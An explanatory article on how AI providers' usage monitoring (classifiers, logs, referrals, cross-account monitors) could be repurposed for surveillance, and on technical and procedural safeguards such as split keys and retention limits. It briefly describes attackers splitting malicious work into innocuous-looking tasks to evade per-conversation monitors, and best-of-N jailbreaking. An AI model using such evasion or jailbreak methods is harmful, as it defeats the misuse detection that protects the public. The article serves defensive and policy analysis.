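# Technical and procedural safeguards against repurposing AI usage monitoring

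## What is AI usage monitoring, and how could it be repurposed?

AI usage monitoring means using software or human reviewers to examine what people send to an AI system and what the system returns. Companies that run chatbots or sell access to language models do it mainly to catch misuse, such as fraud, hacking, threats of violence and attempts to make weapons. The operator is the organisation that runs the service and its monitoring at a given time. A monitor's scope covers what it may look for, whose data it may examine, over what period, and what it may report.

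Repurposing means using a monitoring system, or the data it holds, for a purpose other than the one it was introduced for. An operator could search users' conversations for political opinions, use those conversations for advertising, or pass them to a government that wants to silence its critics. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* points out that monitoring built for safety could be used for surveillance, and that the people being monitored have no technical way to check whether its actual scope matches the stated one.

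### One conversation, from prompt to referral

Suppose a microbiology student asks a chatbot how to keep bacterial samples alive in storage. In the same conversation, she asks for help with a letter to her member of parliament about university funding. The operator has set its monitor to flag "bioweapon synthesis".

Her prompt travels over an encrypted connection, so someone tapping the network can't read it. The operator's servers decrypt it so the model can process it. If she is using another company's product built on the model, that company may attach an identifier for her to each request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets its business customers decide whether to include identifiers and tells them that identifiers help it pinpoint violations.

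The model then writes an answer. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other models through its Azure cloud, describes these models as stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or responses. Any record of the conversation is in the systems around the model.

One of those systems is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Microsoft's filters check prompts and responses in real time. In fields such as biology, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to pick out everything on the subject and a slower reasoning model to judge what the classifier picked (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The classifier would probably pick out the student's question about bacteria, and the reasoning model would probably clear it. The result is a label or a score, and no employee needs to read anything to produce it.

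Monitoring also involves keeping logs. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for business developers' traffic for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. These logs may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. For most of its own models, Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious for up to 90 days. For the outside models it designates "Advanced AI", it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

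Consumer services can keep flagged material much longer. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety classifiers assign to them for up to seven. It can therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the conversation needed to check whether that score was fair.

The operator can also group the student's conversation with others, from her own account or strangers', and look for patterns. This produces new data about people. A Microsoft tool for business customers, for example, generates a list of "potentially abusive users" from the identifiers and content that those customers send. The customer stores the list in its own database and decides which staff may read it.

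A high score or a suspicious pattern raises a flag, which can lead to a person reading the conversation. At Microsoft, authorised employees look up individual requests by number, from secured workstations, after a team manager approves the access. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a small set of approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log that records every time one of them opens a conversation. By default, nobody else at Anthropic can read the conversations it retains under that policy. These controls limit who sees the student's words, but they also show that the operator can make those words readable when it chooses to.

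If the reviewer finds a violation, Microsoft emails the business customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before a suspension. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI may close the account and the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. When OpenAI staff see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, they notify the police.

Such referrals to law enforcement now happen regularly. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), but gave no earlier figure for comparison. A Florida woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported her conversations with Claude, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

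*佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays *USA Today*'s account of another Florida case. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI for describing to ChatGPT a plan to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. He later pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The case is a strong argument for monitoring, since the woman was in real danger, but it also shows how much text can leave the company after one flag.

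### Why operators compare many conversations

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time misses an attack that is visible only across several conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target thirty organisations, and split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security. Anthropic recognised the operation only by combining evidence from separate sessions. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic gives another reason to look beyond single conversations: a thief who uses a company's stolen login is hard to spot without a record of how that company normally behaves.

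Brown and colleagues built a monitor to detect campaigns spread across multiple requests. An ordinary classifier gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A second program turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar requests from all users. The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. When their scores add up to more than a set threshold, a language model checks them together to determine whether they belong to one campaign.

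The researchers hid simulated attack campaigns in harmless traffic. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns while wrongly stopping 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best conventional monitor caught 55% at the same error rate. The gain is moderate and narrows as the harmless traffic grows. At an error rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly stop about 14,700 of them.

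This kind of comparison needs stored data, and nobody knows in advance whose data will matter, so the operator has to keep some record of everyone's. That conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI restates that commitment in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), except that it keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. The conflict became a commercial dispute in 2026, when Anthropic required 30-day retention for its most capable models.

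Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the archive that someone could search later, but the classifier still examines each exchange as it happens. An operator could comply fully with ZDR and still change what the classifier looks for.

### Changing one sentence

Older classifiers happened to offer some protection against repurposing. Developers trained each one on thousands of labelled examples, and it could recognise only the kinds of content those examples covered. To turn a weapons classifier into a detector of political views, someone had to collect and label new examples, then retrain it. That took time and money, and it involved enough people that one of them might object.

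Many current monitors instead apply a written policy supplied by the operator. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models, takes a policy and a piece of content and determines whether the content falls under the policy. OpenAI says it can apply "any policy" a developer writes, without retraining, and uses a similar internal tool in its own products. Operators want this flexibility so they can update their rules within hours as misuse changes.

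The same flexibility lets an operator replace "flag conversations about bioweapon synthesis" with "flag conversations that reveal political affiliation" without changing the classifier, logs, clusters or review queue. The system then flags the student's letter to parliament instead of her question about bacteria. She doesn't notice the change because she is never shown the instruction.

More than one product works this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that accepts a custom policy as free text and can list the categories a message violates. Even a model trained on a fixed list of harms may accept a different list. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes replacing the built-in categories of Llama-Guard-4-12B, a safety classifier, with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky at run time. Brown and colleagues ran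 their cross-account monitor on a general-purpose model with a prompt about cyber safety. With a prompt about political affiliation, the same clustering could group people who share a cause.

A rewritten monitor might not work well. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its models that work from a written policy, and a person's politics are harder to infer than the subject of a question. But an inaccurate monitor could still do harm, because an operator hunting for dissidents may tolerate many false accusations, and people may censor themselves if they merely suspect they are being watched. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier warnings about this "chilling" effect and about language models making it cheap to classify political dissent.

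### Four kinds of repurposing

Staff who search AI conversations for bioweapons could search the same data for politics if they were given a different instruction. Even an operator with good intentions can come close to doing this. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic guarded against misuse by using *Clio* (2024), a tool that groups conversations by topic and normally shows analysts only summaries, to find clusters about politics and voting. Anthropic acknowledged that such a system could be used for inappropriate monitoring.

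Monitoring can be repurposed by giving its flags to a new recipient, even if the system still searches for the same things. Police, an intelligence service, an employer or a business partner may want the flags for their own reasons. Other transfers keep the original purpose. For example, Google Cloud customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic, also for abuse monitoring. Even so, those customers now depend on the conduct of both Google and Anthropic.

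Old logs can also be put to new uses, including logs of things people wrote under earlier rules. The student's conversation might be stored as evidence for a safety team and later used as training data, for market research or in a lawsuit. Anthropic's privacy policy openly declares a mild example. As quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the policy allows Anthropic to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even when the user has opted out of training. The purposes include better detection of harmful content, which is close to the original purpose. Using the conversations for advertising would be much further from it.

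Finally, someone could use monitoring to target one person, searching by name or account and collecting everything that person wrote, flagged or not. Legitimate enforcement needs some of this ability. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI found that the suspect had evaded an earlier ban with a second account, as Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Better links between accounts might have exposed the second account, but they would also help someone compile a file on a journalist.

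### Events that test a safeguard

Most safeguards hold while the operator is honest and nobody presses it. Four events put them under strain.

Insider misuse is the smallest in scale. A reviewer might look up a former partner, or an engineer might quietly edit the monitor's instruction. A safeguard against the reviewer may not work against the engineer. For example, a record of who opened which conversation does not show who edited the instruction.

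The operator may also change its policy openly, as OpenAI did after the Tumbler Ridge killings. Its systems had detected the suspect's account in June 2025, and the company banned it without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI later said that its changed rules would have sent the messages to law enforcement, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Many people would welcome that change, but it came from a new decision about what to do with a flag, and an operator could loosen its threshold for reporting users in the same way for less defensible reasons.

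Governments and courts can compel an operator to cooperate even if it does not want to. OpenAI's policy on government requests says the company will disclose user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). How much this protects users depends on what the law allows. A court can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, as one did to OpenAI in 2025 during *The New York Times*' copyright suit.

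In a sale or bankruptcy, control passes to people who made none of the original promises. A buyer may acquire the logs, the keys and the authority to rewrite the monitor's instruction all at once. Creditors may see an archive of conversations as an asset to sell.

### Encryption, keys, hashes and signatures

Technical defences against these events rely on a few cryptographic tools. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encrypting business customers' data in storage and on the network. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but an operator that holds the key can still read it, so some services let customers control their own keys. Customer-controlled keys may not cover everything; Google, for example, does not use them for its abuse monitoring logs.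 Ordinary software must also decrypt data before working on it. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer, are meant to protect the data while it is decrypted.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string alone. Anthropic asks business customers to hash any user identifiers they send. Hashing hides the student's name, but all her requests carry the same string, so an analyst can still collect them. Someone with a list of likely identifiers can also hash each one and look for a match.

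A digital signature shows who approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the operator and a customer had both signed the instruction to flag "bioweapon synthesis", a version changed to flag "political affiliation" would fail the check. But a signature doesn't ensure that the monitor uses the signed instruction. Some part of the system has to check the signature before every run and block unsigned instructions, and whoever controls that part could remove the check.

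## What makes a safeguard technical rather than procedural?

A technical safeguard uses a system's design or cryptography to prevent an act or make it detectable, whatever the operator has promised. A procedural safeguard depends on people following a policy, contract, law or internal rule. The signed monitoring instruction relies on both, because cryptography prevents forgery but only the company's rules stop an engineer from deleting the signature check.

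*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains the appeal of technical limits with an example from robotics. A robot too weak to lift more than 5 kg is unlikely to injure anyone, even if its safety training fails. The equivalent for AI monitoring would be a monitor for weapons-related use that could not search for political views, no matter who ran it.

### Where the distinction comes from

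The idea that engineering can control behavior as rules do comes from debates about the early internet. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a magazine essay from 2000, Lessig called software and hardware the regulator of the online world. The internet's basic protocols moved data without identifying the sender or examining the content, so governments found it hard to control who said what. That freedom came from the network's design, and Lessig warned that engineers could change that design. Companies were already adding ways to identify users and rate content.

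One of Lessig's examples was RealJukebox, a program for copying music that secretly examined users' hard disks and reported back to its maker, RealNetworks. When this became public, the company promised not to collect such data. The promise was a procedural safeguard, since RealNetworks could have put the same function into a later version. Lessig thought a technical fix might help, but that law would work well in this case.

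*Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) distinguishes privacy by architecture, which protects people's data through how engineers build a system, from privacy by policy, which protects it through the rules that control the system. *Design for Privacy* (Kafura, 2009), a set of lecture slides on their work, uses the example of a location service. Engineers can build the service so that users never send their location to a central server. If the server receives everyone's location, users depend on rules about who else may see it.

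Spiekermann and Cranor ranked systems in four stages, from full identification of users to complete anonymity, and applied the term "privacy by architecture" only to the two most private stages. Companies that didn't build privacy in had to tell users what they did with data and offer them a choice. Hoepman (2012), in *Privacy Design Strategies*, thought this division was too sharp. He argued that designers should draw on both architecture and policy, because architecture rarely guarantees full privacy and policy alone is not enough. In practice, systems long relied mostly on policy. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) notes that researchers had shown privacy-enhancing technologies to be effective, but that few apart from encryption had become standard.

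Other researchers distinguish "hard" from "soft" privacy by how much people must trust whoever receives their data. *The control over personal data* (Lazaro and Le Métayer, 2015) describes hard privacy as placing as little trust as possible in any third party. Soft privacy assumes that people lose technical control of their data when they hand it over, so they must trust the recipient to some extent. Smart electricity meters can offer hard privacy. The meter calculates the bill in the customer's home, and cryptography stops the customer from cheating, so the company learns only the quarterly fee.

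*Resistance Technologies* (2025) summarises Hoepman's version of the contrast, which is between soft and hard approaches. In the soft approach, regulators or institutions impose consequences after a violation. In the hard approach, designers avoid any single point of failure and treat every exposure of data as a loss of privacy.

AI usage monitoring starts at a disadvantage here because the data, including the student's conversation, are on the operator's servers. Lazaro and Le Métayer point out that people can enforce their own choices only on their own devices, for example by deleting cookies. When someone else holds the data, they must trust the holder to have the right controls and not to bypass them.

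### Controlling what flows to whom

A bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain its aim of allowing useful uses of information without allowing misuse. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces advance decisions about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may do with it. An AI usage monitor with this property would report a user's attempt to make a weapon but reveal nothing about a user's letter to parliament.

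Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. In the student's case, input privacy would mean that whoever processes her conversation cannot read it. Output privacy would mean that whoever receives a flag cannot use it to infer what else she wrote. Input verification would show that the flag came from a real conversation on her account, and output verification would show that the monitor ran the agreed instruction. Flow governance covers who has the authority to change the arrangement, for example by rewriting the instruction.

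A system can do well on some of these and fail on others. An operator could encrypt every log, limit every flag to one word, and still change that word from "bioweapons" to "politics". The encryption would provide input privacy but not flow governance.

Trask and colleagues also explain why these protections are hard to achieve without cryptography. People often have to reveal more than the one fact that matters. A driver who shows her licence to prove her age also reveals her address, and a reviewer who opens the student's conversation to check her question about bacteria also sees her letter. Anyone appointed to oversee the reviewer could also misuse the data. Cryptography can ease both problems, for instance by letting an auditor test data without seeing it.

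A technical safeguard can't retrieve data that has already been shared, so once the police have a copy of a user's conversation, only legal and social sanctions limit what they do with it. It also can't ensure that the data is used for a good purpose. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" because an operator could use them to enforce a harmful flow of information as precisely as a beneficial one.

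### Technical against whom?

Whether a safeguard is technical or procedural can depend on whom it protects against. If an operator encrypts its logs and holds the key, the encryption is a technical safeguard against a thief who steals a disk. It is in practice a procedural safeguard against the operator, because the operator's managers can change the rules for when its software uses the key.

Even widely trusted encryption depends partly on how people behave. Troncoso (2019), in *Privacy & Online Rights*, notes that the encryption of web traffic keeps messages confidential only if services keep their keys secret and the system that certifies their identity works reliably. A user therefore learns fairly little from the label "technical". It is more useful to ask who would have to cooperate to undo the safeguard, whether outsiders would notice, and whether undoing it would expose past data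 or only future data.

#### Which parties must cooperate?

A minimal set of trusted parties is a group whose members could defeat the safeguard together, but not if any one of them refused. They might act out of malice, by mistake or under coercion. If either of two administrators can open the logs alone, each is a minimal set. If opening the logs takes both, the pair is the only minimal set. But if both answer to an executive who can order them to open the logs, the executive is also a minimal set, and requiring a second administrator adds little protection against pressure from the executive.

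The size of the smallest set is the minimum number of parties that must fail before the safeguard does. The number of sets also matters, because each one is a separate way for the safeguard to fail.

#### Would outsiders notice?

How well detection prevents misuse depends on what the operator would lose if caught. *SGX Enforcement of Use-Based Privacy* (Birrell, Gjerdrum and colleagues, 2018) examines how to enforce limits on the use of data when the service that receives it may not respect them. An "accountable" service might break the rules for profit, but it fears discovery enough to avoid any violation an auditor might detect, so detection is enough to restrain it. A "malicious" service breaks the rules even if it might be caught, so the safeguard must make the violation impossible.

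An AI company with many customers to lose is probably accountable in this sense. That can change in a bankruptcy, or if a buyer wants the logs and plans to close the service.

Detecting misuse also requires someone to check for it. In one of Birrell and colleagues' designs, the monitor accepts whatever purpose a program claims and records the claim. A program that makes a false claim still gets the data, and the false claim is discovered only if someone audits the record.

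#### Does it expose the past or only the future?

Troncoso describes Off-the-Record Messaging, a private chat protocol that regularly replaces its encryption keys and deletes the old ones. An attacker who later steals the long-term keys from a participant's device cannot use them to read earlier messages.

An AI operator that deletes its logs after 30 days has similar but weaker protection, because anyone who seizes control of the system gets a month of conversations instead of several years' worth.

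### One letter under five designs

Suppose the student uses the chatbot through her university, which pays the provider that runs it, and someone wants to find out which students have been writing to politicians. The table shows who could read her letter if she sent it last week, under five ways of handling the logs.

| Design | Minimal sets for reading last week's letter | Would outsiders notice? | Data exposed |
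|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | Any one employee with access to the logs | No | Past and future |
| Logs under the provider's key | Any one person at the provider who can use the key or order its use | No | Past and future |
| Logs under the university's key | The university | The provider might | Past and future |
| Key split three ways, any two shares needed | Any two of the three holders | The third holder might | Past and future |
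| No log | None | No, if the provider secretly started one | Future only |

A written policy can limit staff to searching the logs for weapons, but nothing in the system stops an administrator from searching for "member of parliament". Encrypting the logs under the provider's key reduces the number of employees who could do this, but it does not stop a chief executive who can order the search or a buyer who acquires the key along with the disks.

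If the university holds the key, the provider cannot read the student's stored letter without the university's help. This design protects the university, which is the provider's customer, rather than the student. The university can still read the letter if it can download its own logs, and it may be more interested in doing so than the provider because the letter is about university funding.

#### How to split a key

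If the key that decrypts the logs is split between organisations, none of them can read the logs alone. For example, the provider, the university and a privacy charity could each hold a share, with any two shares enough to recover the key. Trask and colleagues mention a physical counterpart, a safe-deposit box that needs several keys to open.

In 1979 Adi Shamir published what is now a standard method for splitting a secret key among several holders. In a simplified version, the key is the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. The provider gets the first of these points, the university the second and the charity the third. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7. A single holder can't, because lines of every slope pass through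 one point, so the key could still be anything. Real systems use very large numbers, a random slope and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share gives no hint of the key.

This method can still give one person the whole key. Whoever creates the shares knows the key and could keep a copy. When two holders combine their shares to check a flagged conversation, either could keep the key and read the rest of the archive. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs, can avoid the second problem by decrypting a single conversation without assembling the key anywhere.

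More broadly, Troncoso says that privacy researchers strongly discourage building in ways to lift a protection selectively, because attackers can exploit them too. A split key is one such way, though a fairly careful one.

#### Keeping no log

If the provider has kept no log, nobody can read last week's letter, including a court or the provider. A later change of policy or owner can't undo that. But not keeping logs is still a promise, and the student can't see whether the provider honours it, so an engineer could start recording tomorrow without her knowledge.

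Keeping no log also has drawbacks. The provider can no longer compare stored conversations to find an attack spread across many accounts. And if the monitor wrongly flags the student's question about bacteria, no one can check the original text to clear her.

In all five designs, the provider can redirect the monitor without anyone else's help, because the monitor reads the student's next prompt before the system encrypts or discards anything.

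Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would close this gap in principle. Troncoso describes its fully general form as far from practical. Gloria Z reports that researchers seem to agree that trusted hardware is the more practical way to run AI models privately.

### How much does splitting a key help?

Suppose each of the three holders would give in to pressure with probability 0.2, and that each decides independently. The figure is only an illustration. Three different pairs could give in while the remaining holder refuses, so the calculation is:

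- Exactly two give in: 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096
- All three give in: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008
- Two or more give in: 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

A single holder would give in with probability 0.2, so splitting the key roughly halves the risk. Requiring all three shares would cut it to 0.008, but then losing one share would lock everyone out, including legitimate reviewers. Adding parties reduces the risk only when they have to act together. If each of the three had a complete key, the risk would be much higher than with one holder, because the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488.

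The benefit of splitting the key also depends on how likely each holder is to give in. If that probability is *p*, the chance that two or more of the three give in is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is 0.05, this is about 0.007, roughly a seventh of the risk with one holder. When *p* is 0.5, splitting the key has no benefit. When *p* is 0.6, the risk is 0.648 with three holders, higher than with one.

The holders' independence matters just as much. If one authority can try to compel all three at once and has a 0.2 probability of succeeding, the risk returns to 0.2, so three companies subject to the same court order may offer little more protection than one. Likewise, if the provider buys one of the other holders, it has two shares and can open the archive alone.

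Splitting the key also makes pressure more visible. Suppose an authority approaches independent holders one at a time and stops when it has two shares. The chance that the first two both give in is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The authority has a further 0.064 chance of getting two shares after one holder refuses. That holder knows about the demand and, if the law allows, can warn the public.

### Is every safeguard procedural in the end?

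A sceptic could say there is no real distinction between technical and procedural safeguards, because people write encryption software, generate keys, make chips and install updates, and any of them could be careless, corrupt or under orders.

Technical safeguards still depend on people. As Lessig put it, "People write the code." Troncoso warns that using secure hardware means trusting its manufacturer not to leak the data or the key. Gloria Z adds that proof of which program is running doesn't show that the program respects privacy, so somebody still has to examine it. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that technical mechanisms can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but he lists software updates among the challenges.

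But safeguards that all rely on people can still differ greatly in strength, depending on how many people must fail and how visible their failure would be. One administrator can get around the written policy by running a single search, and nobody outside the company finds out. Opening the archive under the split key requires two separate organisations to give in, and a third may raise the alarm.

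Technical safeguards still need procedural ones. Cryptography can make the charity's share useless on its own, but it can't make the charity refuse an improper request. That requires clear rules about which requests to accept, staff who follow them, and enough money to defend a refusal in court. These determine whether the charity's chance of giving in is closer to 0.05 or 0.6.

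## What do policies, contracts and staff rules prevent?

A provider can forbid its staff to search for the student's letter. The rule might be in its privacy policy, its contract with the university or its instructions to reviewers. It works if employees obey it and managers punish those who don't. If the managers break the rule themselves, it can only be enforced by someone outside the company who finds out and has the power to act.

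### Limits on purpose and time

A purpose limit restricts data to stated uses. Inside a company, lawyers or privacy staff usually enforce it by reviewing any project that needs the data. If the advertising team asked for the monitoring logs, the reviewers should refuse. The limit also rules out uses that nobody foresaw when the company built the system, because it allows only the stated ones.

How much a policy rules out depends on its wording. When Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep some conversations in June 2026, it promised not to use them to train new Claude models "or for any non-safety-related purpose" (*Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a forum thread started by lebovic). A search for bioweapons is clearly related to safety. An operator under political pressure could argue that a search for people planning violent protests is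 also related to safety, and then widen it to anyone planning a protest.

Under the purpose limitation rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards apply. Using the student's question about bacteria to correct a weapons classifier would probably pass this test, but using her letter to target political advertising would almost certainly fail, and the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions. The company applies the test first, however, and a regulator may never see the result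 unless someone complains.

A retention limit requires the company to delete data after a set period. Software usually does this, but staff control the schedule and a court can override it. For example, a court order in *The New York Times*' lawsuit overrode OpenAI's deletion schedule until 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

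The monitor's instruction also affects how long conversations are kept, because companies make exceptions to their deletion rules for flagged ones. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the business conversations it keeps under its June rule, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. If someone changed the instruction to look for politics instead of weapons, the system would flag political conversations, and the company could then keep them past the deadline.

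### Approval, logs and audits

Access rules, such as Microsoft's requirement for a manager's approval, make it harder for a reviewer to look up a former partner. Anthropic normally gives reviewers access only after an automated flag, and they cannot alter the log of who opened what.

A log deters misuse only if someone reads it. Eligible organisations can add "access transparency" logs to Anthropic's service. Logs of this kind are meant to show customers when a provider's staff open their data. The university might receive these logs, but the student would not.

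Many companies also give contractors access to conversations. After reports that contractors had seen Facebook users' private conversations with Meta's chatbots, Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle it. Contractors on personalisation projects may see some personal information, and Meta treats unauthorised sharing as a violation of its data policies. Meta writes these rules and is the first to investigate breaches.

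Outside auditors add a check, although the company usually chooses them, pays them and describes the controls they will test. They often examine only a sample. If reviewers opened 10,000 conversations in a year, ten of them without a legitimate reason, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have about a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵) of picking at least one of the ten.

Software that checked every access against the list of flags would do much better, because it would catch anyone who opened an unflagged conversation. But it would not catch an engineer who rewrote the monitor's instruction so that it flagged the student's letter, because the reviewer who read the letter would be following the procedure exactly.

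### Zero data retention as a contract

Business customers can negotiate stronger protections than a published policy offers. If their contract requires zero data retention (ZDR), they can usually cancel or sue when the provider breaks that term. In the student's case, those rights would belong to the university. To use them, the university would have to discover that the provider had kept data on servers it cannot inspect.

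A ZDR contract also may not extend to the provider's next product. Anthropic's customers learned this in 2026.

#### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* designated both as models whose abilities create "elevated risk if misused". Businesses using them had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and responses for at least 30 days, even if they had zero data retention on other Claude models. The rule also applied to access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

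Anthropic gave the same basic reason for keeping data as Brown and colleagues gave for their cross-account monitor. It hoped to catch attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also mentioned state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

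Automated systems examined the retained conversations, and people could read them only through the controlled route described above. Anthropic also exempted conversations under safety investigation from deletion. It referred customers to a technical white paper for details of the threats it had considered and its privacy controls. The paper is titled *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*.

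Customers with ZDR had to turn retention on themselves before they could use the new models. They could do this in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, although customers on Microsoft's cloud needed a separate subscription. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says that using such a model "voids" a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic. Anthropic had not applied the change to old conversations or to older models, but a bank that had negotiated ZDR for Claude could not use the newest model on the same terms.

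#### The objections and the partial reversal

In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Some customers had legal reasons to object. Anthropic later explained that many worked under rules about who could see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. If another company stored their data, they might also have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. In the forum thread, one programmer pointed out that when an AI agent works on software, "all traffic"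 can mean a company's entire codebase. The programmer also objected to Anthropic's promise to delete data after 30 days in "almost all cases", because "almost" set no firm limit.

OpenAI, a competitor, then offered different terms. In August, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns of misuse across conversations while preserving zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic partly relented on 1 September. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. It also offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until that system was ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company believed the new system could protect privacy as well as ZDR does while still letting the company police malicious use. The Stack noted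 that monitoring remained compulsory.

Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to its list on 9 November. The table shows the terms in force in late November, according to the current version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* and its companion page on retention.

| Customer and model | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| Business with a ZDR agreement, using older Claude models | No prompts or responses, subject to the agreement's exceptions |
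| Business using Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 on standard terms | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days |
| Eligible business using Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 in its own internal applications | No prompts or responses, under a temporary ZDR arrangement |
| Approved partner using Mythos 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days |
| Consumer with a free or paid personal plan | Conversations, under separate consumer rules |

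CX Today's headline is therefore wrong about Mythos, which never received the exemption. Some companies that build products on Claude may offer the temporary ZDR to their own business customers. The real-time classifiers keep running, as under any ZDR. Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

Customers got Anthropic to change course when a regulator might have taken years to do so, but these customers were unusually powerful. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 of them, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Consumers did not have zero data retention (ZDR) in June and still did not get it in September.

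The dispute also showed how hard it can be to follow a rule published on a web page. The current page still contains the June sentence ruling out ZDR wherever these models can be accessed, and the exemption is in a separate section further down. The retention page no longer refers readers to the white paper, as it did in July. A customer who wants to prove what the terms were in July needs a saved copy.

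### When a company breaks its promise

US law relies heavily on holding companies to what they have told people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which can include breaking a privacy promise. One FTC case closely resembles repurposing a safety system. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use that information to target them. Twitter agreed in 2022 to pay a $150 million penalty.

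A 2011 FTC order already barred Twitter from misleading users about privacy and required independent assessments of its security every two years. Its misuse of phone numbers for advertising still went on for six years. Checking whether a company protects phone numbers from hackers does not necessarily reveal how its advertising staff use them. Users learned of the practice when Twitter disclosed it in 2019, and the penalty went to the government rather than to them.

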